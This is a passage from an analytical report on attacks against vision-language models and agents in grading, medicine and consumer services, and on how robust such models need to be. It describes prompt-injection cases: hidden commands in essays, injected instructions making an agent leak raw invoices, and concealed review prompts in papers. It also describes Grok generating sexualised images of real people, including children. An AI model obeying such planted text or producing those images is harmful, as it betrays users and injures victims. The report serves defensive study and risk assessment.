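Research on AI grading mostly measures whether the AI agrees with a human marker. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares the two for essays, and *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) does so for handwritten university exams. In the exam study, the AI's total scores correlated at 0.97 with the human scores and averaged 0.68 marks higher. No published experiment appears to have given teachers false AI grades to see whether they would correct them.

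Good average agreement does little to protect against a single cheat. If one student in a class of 200 gained 20 marks through a hidden command, the class average would rise by only 0.1 marks. A teacher who marked the script before seeing the AI's grade would notice the difference, but the AI would then save no marking time. A teacher who only looks over the AI's grades is in much the same position as the radiologists who were shown suggested ratings, and seems likely to be similarly biased, especially when marking essays, where a slightly generous mark is easy to justify.

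### Users who approve an agent's actions

There is more evidence about people who supervise agents, and most of it is discouraging. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with secretly compromised agents. In one task, participants chose a job candidate while hidden text in a CV skewed the agent's ranking. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported noticing anything unusual. The share was 7.3% for a medical report based on a tampered questionnaire, although participants rated this task the most serious of the nine.

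A reminder beside every answer raised the overall share of participants who reported something unusual to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to only 25%. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the improvement is less certain than the low baseline.

People do better when their only job is to review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but an injected instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into the report. The final request, to send a report to an approved auditor, looks harmless. The researchers compared four displays, each with 20 volunteers.

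| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

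More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it better is uncertain. Of the last two displays, the better-organised one did 7.9 percentage points better after adjustment, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Approving 24.2% of unsafe requests is still a high failure rate if an attacker can try repeatedly. With four independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time (1 − 0.758⁴). The real figure could be lower, because a user who spotted the first attempt might shut the agent down. But half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, and people who see a malicious request only once in several hundred would probably pay less attention.

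Reports from ordinary use support that worry. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

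Letting users set rules in advance could reduce the number of approval prompts, but it didn't improve protection in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its task even though no one was attacking it. Those who set their own rules mostly chose "ask me", which meant they still had to decide later. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. Users had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under these rules.

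Supervision still helps somewhat. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some tasks on manipulative websites themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing others. According to the paper's table, people avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than when doing the tasks themselves in 10 of 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having identified the trick. But they concentrated on what the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page.

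### Second readers, biopsies and appeals

Human checks work much better when they don't start from the model's answer. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The results from Taib and colleagues allow a rough calculation for cancers that the AI misses, assuming that the two readers' mistakes are independent:

- If neither reader uses the AI and each finds 71% of the cancers, both miss 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8%.
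- If only one reader uses it, both miss 0.29 × 0.61, or about 18%.
- If both use it and each finds 39%, both miss 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%.

Radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the true figures would be higher. But the calculation shows how much of a second reader's benefit is lost if both readers rely on the same manipulated AI.

Pesapane's team recommends that radiologists read each image and record their opinion before they see the AI's. The team's results suggest that this is only a partial defence, since radiologists who had already given a correct reading still switched to the false rating about a third of the time. The record would at least show the disagreement, so a colleague could look at the scan again.

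Doctors also have evidence that the experiments left out, because they can examine the patient, order another kind of test or compare the scan with older ones. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* thought that about a third of the added tumours called for an immediate biopsy or operation. A biopsy that found only healthy tissue would expose the forgery, but the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. If an attacker erased a real tumour from a scan, the scan would not prompt a biopsy. A later scan might reveal the tumour, unless the attacker still had access and altered that scan too.

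Appeals against grades also tend to miss manipulation that raises a mark, since pupils rarely contest marks that are too high. But they are a good check against somebody else lowering a pupil's mark, provided a teacher rereads the work without looking at the AI's grade.

### Patients on their own

People who ask an assistant about their health at home have no one else checking the answers, and they are worse than doctors at recognising false ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. The tool's written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Bad advice did not reduce primary care doctors' accuracy, although they too deferred more to the AI if they saw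 its answer before forming their own opinion.

Orson Xu, who led the study, wants health assistants to state clearly when people shouldn't rely on an answer. This would help when an assistant is unsure of its answer, but perhaps not when someone has manipulated it. In the skin experiment by Güler and colleagues, the models' average stated confidence didn't fall when a false label had misled them.

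A patient who gets a false alarm about a mole will often show it to a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but a patient who is falsely reassured has less reason to go. Many people in KFF's poll hadn't followed up with a doctor after using AI for health advice, and those the AI had reassured may well have been less likely to. A reassured patient might not discover the error until the mole changes.

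## Reported incidents in health, schools and consumer services

The best-documented misuse outside the laboratory is much simpler than most of the attacks in the experiments, and doesn't rely on hidden text or pixels altered to fool the model. Exam candidates have worn smart glasses that can photograph the questions, and people have used a chatbot to edit photographs of strangers so that they appear undressed. There is far less evidence of deliberate attacks on medical models, and it is hard to tell whether such attacks are rare or go unnoticed.

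### Smart glasses in exam rooms

Most of the known cases date from 2026. In May, exam staff in South Korea caught three people wearing AI glasses in certification exams for electrical and fire-protection engineers, as Jung reports in *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (2026). They later caught two more in an English test that employers often use in hiring. The Korea Financial Investment Association banned another Korean candidate from all its exams for five years, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Financial Analyst Exam* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The engineering cases are the most worrying, because a cheat could have qualified to work on fire-protection systems without understanding them.

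A candidate in Taiwan wore AI glasses during an entrance exam for medicine and dentistry. According to Liu, supervisors noticed the candidate staring oddly at the paper, inspected the glasses and found the frame was giving off heat. The OECD's *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Taiwan University Entrance Exam* (2026) reports that the institution was National Taiwan University and that the candidate's score was void.

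Two universities punished students for having smart glasses in the exam room. South China Agricultural University in Guangzhou disciplined several students for bringing in smart glasses and other electronic devices, according to Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026). In September, Times Higher Education reported that the University of Auckland in New Zealand had disciplined a student who took AI glasses into a test despite an explicit warning. A rule against possession suits this kind of cheating because possession is easier to prove than use, which leaves no trace on the exam paper.

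Camera glasses were a problem in exams before they had AI. In 2024, Japanese police referred a teenager to prosecutors for allegedly photographing university entrance exam questions with such glasses and sharing them with outsiders. That method relied on people who could answer the questions but might report the cheating, and a vision-language model removes the need for them.

These reports cover only about a dozen people, while Meta and its partner Ray-Ban sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Students in China can also rent a pair for the equivalent of $6 to $12 a day, according to Futurism's *Through AI Tinted Glasses*. Corbin, the assessment researcher at Deakin University, told Times Higher Education that most cases come to light by chance, when someone sees something or informs on a classmate. The real number of cheats is probably much higher, but these cases are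 not a sound basis for estimating it.

Exam bodies have mostly responded with inspections. China required staff to screen all glasses at its national university entrance exam in June 2026. South Korea's education ministry told regional offices to list AI glasses as prohibited and to watch candidates closely. Its college entrance exam already banned all electronic devices, so the order mainly clarifies what supervisors should look for.

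Korean universities set their own exam rules, and many were slower to act. In August, Seoul National University had yet to discuss AI glasses, and three other leading universities had no specific guidelines. Chung-Ang University's medical college had banned the glasses a year earlier and told supervisors to look out for thick frames and for candidates who keep touching their glasses. Thick frames are already a less useful sign, because the glasses Samsung unveiled in July 2026 have slim frames and communicate by voice instead of through a display.

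England's exams regulator has also warned about smart glasses. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reports that using a device of any kind is already the most common form of cheating by students there. This doesn't show how many cases involved AI, since a phone with saved notes would also count.

### Photo answers during the gaokao

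Companies in China also tried to stop their models from answering exam questions during the 2025 gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which about 13.4 million people took in early June. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent and Moonshot switched off photo recognition in Yuanbao and Kimi during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused to answer questions about a test paper.

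Before the 2026 exam, the major platforms announced similar controls. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that they planned to block photo recognition and explanations only while candidates were sitting the exam, and to keep answering everyday questions. Online homework tools for younger pupils would also restrict their answers. The article predates the exam, so it cannot confirm that the companies kept these promises. The article also states that all four chatbots disabled photo recognition in 2025, which conflicts with Ding's account. Ding's account is more convincing on this point because it quotes different replies from different chatbots.

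Switching off all image input is hard to get around because the model never receives the question. A selective block works only if the model recognises an exam question, and it may not recognise a single diagram cropped from the page. A selective block also blocks some honest users. According to TechSpot, Doubao gave the same refusal when a user insisted that a question had nothing to do with an exam. The refusal makes sense because someone cheating would say the same thing, but a younger pupil with ordinary homework could not have got an answer either.

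Nearly everyone who lost the service in a full block was not taking the gaokao, such as a patient with a printed lab result or a tourist with a menu. China has about 1.4 billion inhabitants, and fewer than one in a hundred was taking the exam. The candidates weren't allowed phones anyway. The exam takes about nine hours spread over several days, so most people could wait, but a blind person who needs to know what is written on a medicine box may not be able to.

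Selective blocking seems the better choice for a general assistant. Neither method covers foreign models or models that run on the candidate's own device, so neither will stop a determined cheat. Both mainly stop candidates who would use whatever app they already have, and many of those would probably give up at the first refusal. The full block would then add little protection and disrupt everyone else much more. None of these reports includes an estimate of how much cheating either method prevented.

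Conditions in China were also unusually favourable for suspending a service, because millions of candidates sit the gaokao on the same days and a few companies run the most popular chatbots. A university with its own exam timetable couldn't expect AI companies to do this for every test.

### Grok and photographs of real people

The largest incident involved image editing, in which a model takes a picture and a request and produces a new picture instead of a written answer. Many assistants offer image editing and image reading in the same chat window, but safeguards for one may not cover the other. For example, a filter that checks written answers for harmful advice would not catch a harmful picture.

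Grok is the assistant made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a recently added feature that let people alter online photographs of real people by typing a short request. Grok has an account on X, so users could make the request in a post and Grok would publish the result for anyone to see.

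Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. They didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok carried out plain requests.

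Three organisations estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised:

- *The New York Times*, where Conger and colleagues published their article, put the share at 41% or more, which is 1.8 million images. It counted only images of women. Two AI models sorted 525,000 of the pictures, and reporters checked a selection by hand.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, included men and children and covered a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives its result as 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%. That implies about three million in total.
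- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of these people appeared to be women.

The estimates are closer to each other than the headline totals suggest. Taking 81% of AI Forensics' 53% gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's figure for women. But none of the organisations counted victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, a definition that includes Musk's own bikini picture. The totals don't show how many pictures depicted real people who hadn't consented, or how many showed the same person.

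The estimate for children rests on a much smaller count. The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000 over eleven days. Chance variation in the sample alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. Even 19,000 such images would be a very serious failure. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is the middle of the range, and the centre's definition of "sexualised" is not a legal one.

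X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it announced that nobody could use Grok's account to produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

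### What regulators did about Grok

Some governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and on 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such images. Quartz reports that more than 30 state attorneys general also alleged that Grok made abuse easy.

Formal decisions took longer. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X Corp. and xAI had violated the country's privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. This finding is stronger evidence of why the incident happened than the press estimates, because it follows an official investigation. But according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said his office couldn't effectively enforce the law and asked for stronger powers.

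Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and had not reached a decision by its latest update on 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has set aside the part about X's duties towards children for now, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. That fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

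The British case may still leave a gap around standalone chatbots. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about them. X has duties because its users share content with each other, but someone who makes an image in a separate app may share it elsewhere or not at all.

The Irish privacy regulator is examining whether X broke EU data protection rules, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. The European Commission is separately investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. A platform that can leave a new feature out of this assessment can also avoid planning for its misuse. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports without mentioning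 Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

The EU has since specifically banned systems made to produce child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a further provision against selling systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This provision matters more for general assistants, because companies don't sell them as undressing tools. Its effect will depend on what regulators and courts accept as "reasonable". Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when authorities have yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously.

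### Pictures of pupils

Pupils are easy targets because their classmates usually have photographs of them. *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* describes how Grok sexualised a selfie that a schoolgirl had taken before school and posted.

Pupils were using AI to make nude images of each other before Grok had the feature. In July 2024, a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation for spreading AI-generated nude images of girls in the town of Almendralejo. They had taken ordinary photographs from the girls' social media accounts and used an app made to digitally undress people in photos. The court couldn't recall copies that others had saved.

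A school can block a dedicated undressing app on its network without losing anything useful. Blocking a general assistant is harder because pupils also use it for homework, and a school block doesn't affect their phones at home. The company that runs the assistant is in a better position to prevent this misuse, because it can refuse the request or check the picture before the user receives it.

### Hidden instructions in real use

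People have also used prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, by authors from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI models to review the papers favourably. The authors had concealed the instructions in white or tiny type. A pupil who hides a command in an essay has the same motive, which is to get a good assessment from a reader who may be using a model to do the assessing.

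This case involved text, not images. Software that extracts a file's text passes white text to the model, but a VLM that processes the page as an image receives only a blank area. An image-based version would need text faint enough for a person to overlook but clear enough for the model to read, like the pale blue text in the Comet demonstration.

Criminals have manipulated images to fool other kinds of AI, as in NIST's example of phishing pages. These changes disguised the pages but gave the detector no instructions, so they are closer to adversarial perturbations than to prompt injection.

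Real attacks on assistants that read the screen could be hard to recognise. If a picture on a web page made an agent forward a private email, the user might still get a normal answer to their question and learn of the leak weeks later, if at all. By then the page could have changed, and a company that hadn't kept the agent's screenshots would have little chance of finding the cause.

### Health lawsuits without an attacker

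The health cases that reached US courts in 2026 concern alleged mistakes by ChatGPT. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism sued OpenAI in July. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit. She died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

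These are allegations, and Tanatarova's account mentions neither images nor anyone who manipulated the answers. If the allegations are true, an attacker could do serious harm with an ordinary-sounding reassurance.

Some attacks may also go unrecognised in court records. A patient harmed by a manipulated answer would know what the model had told them but probably not why, so their lawyer would describe it as a bad answer and sue the model's developer. A draft bill in Utah would settle who can be held responsible when AI errors harm patients, including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations. A hospital facing such a claim would have a reason to check whether someone had tampered with the image, and could do so if it still had the original file.

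### Why clinical attacks are hard to find

The evidence that anyone has deliberately attacked a VLM in a clinic is much weaker than the evidence of misuse in exams or with Grok. The hidden-text attacks and forged scans were experiments, and the billing fraud in the *Science* article was hypothetical, though someone may still have attempted a real attack.

One possible explanation is that few clinics yet rely on these models. The products that draft chest X-ray reports still lack US clearance, and an attacker gains little by manipulating a tool that hospitals hardly use. This explanation fits the present situation well but would no longer hold if the products became common.

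Attackers may also have easier options, such as ransomware or submitting somebody else's scan. This explanation is convincing for most financially motivated crimes, but less so for attacks meant to harm a particular patient unnoticed.

Finally, attacks may happen without anyone recognising them. Radiologists miss some cancers even when nobody has tampered with the scan, so a cancer hidden by an attacker would look like an ordinary mistake. The hospital might review the radiologist's work without examining the file. If there had been 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lack of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence against a small number of attacks, but better evidence against thousands.

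The lack of reports is probably due mainly to how little the models are used at present, which limits every kind of attacker. If so, reports should start to appear as more hospitals adopt them. But if attacks are going undetected, there may be no reports even when attacks are common, and a hospital may have no recorded attacks simply because it never compares its files with the originals.

### What news-based databases count

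The OECD's incident database groups news articles into entries, each with a summary labelled "AI generated". The database is useful for finding cases, but the number of entries is a misleading guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

The same event can appear more than once. The Taiwanese exam case has its own entry, and the OECD's *AI-Powered Smart Glasses Facilitate Exam Cheating in East Asia* covers cheating in Taiwan again in a regional roundup. The OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) is a separate entry from June about images people had made months earlier. If every regulator's decision on Grok produced a new entry, the incident count would rise even without further misuse.

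The summaries can also overstate the evidence. According to the OECD's *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Exams*, multiple students in Guangzhou used AI glasses to cheat. But Global Times' account of the university's notice refers to students who brought in "smart glasses and other electronic devices", so some of them may have had only a phone or an earpiece. The Canadian entry mentions "mandated corrective actions", although the commissioner complained of lacking effective enforcement powers.

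Reporters can miss even visible cheating. Liu described the two English-test cases as South Korea's first with AI glasses, but Jung reports that exam staff had caught the three engineering candidates earlier the same month. Liu's article omits these earlier cases, which bear most directly on public safety.

Reported incidents exclude manipulation that nobody notices. A hot frame or an odd stare can expose a candidate wearing smart glasses, and reporters can then cover the university's punishment. But a hidden command that raises a grade, or a false label that hides a tumour, may never produce a complaint. The Grok estimates similarly omit images people made privately in its app and on its website, because researchers could count only those that Grok's account posted publicly.

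Random checks would give better estimates of hidden misuse than news reports do. If teachers searched 300 randomly chosen AI-graded scripts for planted commands and found none, their school could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its AI-graded scripts contained a command the teachers would have recognised.

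## From the evidence to robustness requirements

A school can search pupils' scripts for planted commands to find out how often they try to cheat its grading model. The robustness the model needs also depends on how often the commands work, what share of the false grades teachers miss, and how much harm each missed grade does. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the total harm. An organisation can then decide how much harm it would accept and estimate how robust its model must be to stay within that limit.

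### Expected harm as a product

For one kind of attack over one year, the expected harm is:

H = N × a × s × u × d

Here N is the number of times people use the system, a is the share of uses that someone attacks, s is the attack success rate, u is the share of successful attacks that nobody catches in time, and d is the severity, or average damage per uncaught attack. The success rate should include only errors that the attack causes, because an attack adds no harm when the model misses a tumour it would have missed anyway.

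The table works through three invented examples. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of real attacks.

| Factor | Hospital | Exam board | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 10,000 scans that show serious disease | 200,000 scripts | 1 billion agent tasks |
| Share attacked | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack success | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Share not caught | 40% | 100% | 80% |
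| Severity | 3 years of life | 0.1 university places lost by others | $1,000 |
| Expected harm | 6 years of life | 50 places | $80,000 |

Halving any factor halves the harm, so the dominant factor is the one that could plausibly change the most. In the hospital, that is the share of scans attacked. The success rate could at most double, and the share of attacks not caught could increase at most two and a half times. But malicious software in the image archive could alter every scan instead of one in a thousand, which would raise the expected harm from 6 years of life lost to 6,000. Even if the hospital discovered the software after a month, the loss would be about 500 years of life.

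For the exam board, the share not caught matters most. It is 100% because nobody rereads the scripts, and the board could greatly reduce it by checking some of them. The share attacked could also rise sharply if pupils passed a working command around online, but a command that appeared in thousands of scripts would be easy to find if anyone looked.

The harm from attacks on the assistant depends mostly on how much damage each one does. If the assistant can only describe pictures, each of the 80 uncaught attacks a year might waste $10 worth of someone's time, for a total of $800. If it can empty a $50,000 savings account, the same 80 attacks would cost $4 million.

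The share attacked is the hardest figure to estimate. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US regulator's guidance for manufacturers, states that historical data and modelling cannot supply the likelihood of a security incident. It recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and it allows manufacturers to assume the worst case. This is a good reason not to treat the table's totals as forecasts, but they are still useful for comparing scenarios whose likelihoods are unknown, such as a single altered scan and a compromised archive.

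It also turns an acceptable level of harm into a limit on the success rate. If T is the number of uncaught successes an organisation would accept in a year, then:

highest acceptable s = T / (N × a × u)

Suppose the hospital would accept one disease missed through tampering every ten years, so T is 0.1. If attackers alter ten scans a year and doctors fail to catch 40% of the resulting errors, the attack success rate can be no higher than 0.1/(10 × 0.4), or 2.5%. If attackers altered all 10,000 scans, the limit would be 0.0025%. A much more robust model might meet the first limit, but the second is so low that the hospital would do better to protect the archive.

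### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Average accuracy describes how a model performs on images that nobody selected to make it fail, but an attacker can select such images. Doctors checking the model's output can miss the resulting errors, because scans that are hard for the model are often hard for them too.

Suppose half of the scans are easy and half are hard. On easy scans, the attack succeeds 20% of the time and doctors miss 10% of the resulting errors. On hard scans, the figures are 80% and 70%. The averages are 50% and 40%, as in the hospital example, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 20% of attacks would get past both the model and the doctor. But an attacker who altered only hard scans would succeed 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, nearly three times the estimate.

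The FDA's guidance makes a similar point about software faults. A fault that appears only occasionally in normal use may be acceptable, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can cause it continuously. A manufacturer that judged the fault by its usual frequency would badly underestimate the danger.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

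1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, the per-attempt success rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Limiting the number of attempts is often easier. With only five attempts at 1%, an attacker has about a 5% chance of success, so suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests is a fairly simple way to gain a lot of protection.

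Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with a single attempt. The formula would give 45% after 100 attempts, but Anthropic measured 4.8%. Some situations were probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones achieved little. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from one persistent attacker. But if a malicious web page reaches 100 different users and the attack has a 1% success rate, there will be one victim on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

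### What a test can prove

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent trials, all unsuccessful | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
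| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is the number of cancer patients in the oncology experiments. A hospital that tested its model once on each of 18 patients and saw no attack succeed could still have a model that fails for one attacked patient in seven. Establishing the 2.5% limit in the hospital example takes about 120 trials without a successful attack, and the limit for a compromised archive takes about 120,000.

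A single success increases the number of trials needed. After one success in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take roughly 4,750 trials in total, with no further successes. Testers should therefore choose the number of trials in advance. Otherwise, a company could keep testing until the result looked good.

Repeating the test on the same images doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company attacks each of 18 images 167 times, for 3,006 trials. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per image and ρ measures how alike the results for one image are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,006 trials count as about 36 independent trials, and if none succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 8% instead of 0.1%.

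The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Three thousand failed attempts with false labels would be no evidence about altered pixels, or about a type of false label invented later. A tester who searches for weaknesses can find some that a fixed set of attacks misses, and one success proves that a weakness exists. But a skilled tester's failure to find one is hard to translate into a rate, so an organisation needs both kinds of test.

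### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's official text, *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold. They must also be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to change the systems' outputs. Where appropriate, developers must have measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

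That description is broad enough to include a false label on a scan or a command in an essay, although the article doesn't mention images or prompt injection. It is less clear whether a pupil who submits such an essay counts as an unauthorised third party, because the pupil has permission to submit the work but not to manipulate the grade.

Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not an attack success rate. A hospital could therefore compare the stated accuracy of two products without learning which is more vulnerable to attack.

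*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which deals with general-purpose models. It distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes, such as data that differ from the model's training data. The distinction matters for VLMs because a product could handle blurred scans from an unfamiliar scanner well and still follow a command in the corner of a sharp scan.

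Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards could make "appropriate" more precise. Under the law, a system that meets the official harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

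### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The second includes a model that grades exams, and the fourth includes one that checks whether candidates are wearing smart glasses. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended use, so a general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because a pupil photographs homework with it.

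The Act covers AI in medical devices through Annex I, a list of existing product-safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, places the two medical-device regulations in Section A of that list. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment.

None of these requirements applies yet. The July amendment moved the date for Annex III systems, including those used in education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I systems, including medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The amendment cites the late standards as one reason for the delay.

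Older grading systems may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems that are on the market before December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include older grading systems at state schools. The exemption could give a company a reason to launch a grading system early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make it more robust.

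The Act's most specific rule for general assistants is its new ban on non-consensual sexual images of people. Under the amendment's recitals (the explanatory text before the legal articles), an assistant's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Developers must also consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards. The amendment names the harm and some defences, such as refusal training and filters, but again sets no acceptable failure rate.

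### The FDA's guidance for medical devices

The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance isn't binding. But since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking authorisation for internet-connected devices to submit cybersecurity information, and the guidance explains what the FDA expects.

Some of its recommendations fit attacks on VLMs well. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit, which would include a scan on its way to the model. They should also describe how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, such as malicious software in an archive. The security objectives include assurance that data come from the right source (authenticity) and that nobody has changed them (integrity).

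The FDA wants companies to test for misuse and unexpected inputs, and to have testers try to break in. The test report should state how independent and expert the testers were, how long they worked, what they tried and what they found. These details help a reviewer judge a test that found no problems, since two days of testing by the company's own developers is much weaker evidence than two months by outsiders. The FDA's recommendations on risk assessment and testing include no maximum attack success rate and no specific test with manipulated images.

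An earlier FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more specific about AI. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the threats named in the draft include inputs crafted to deceive a model. But the draft is labeled "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

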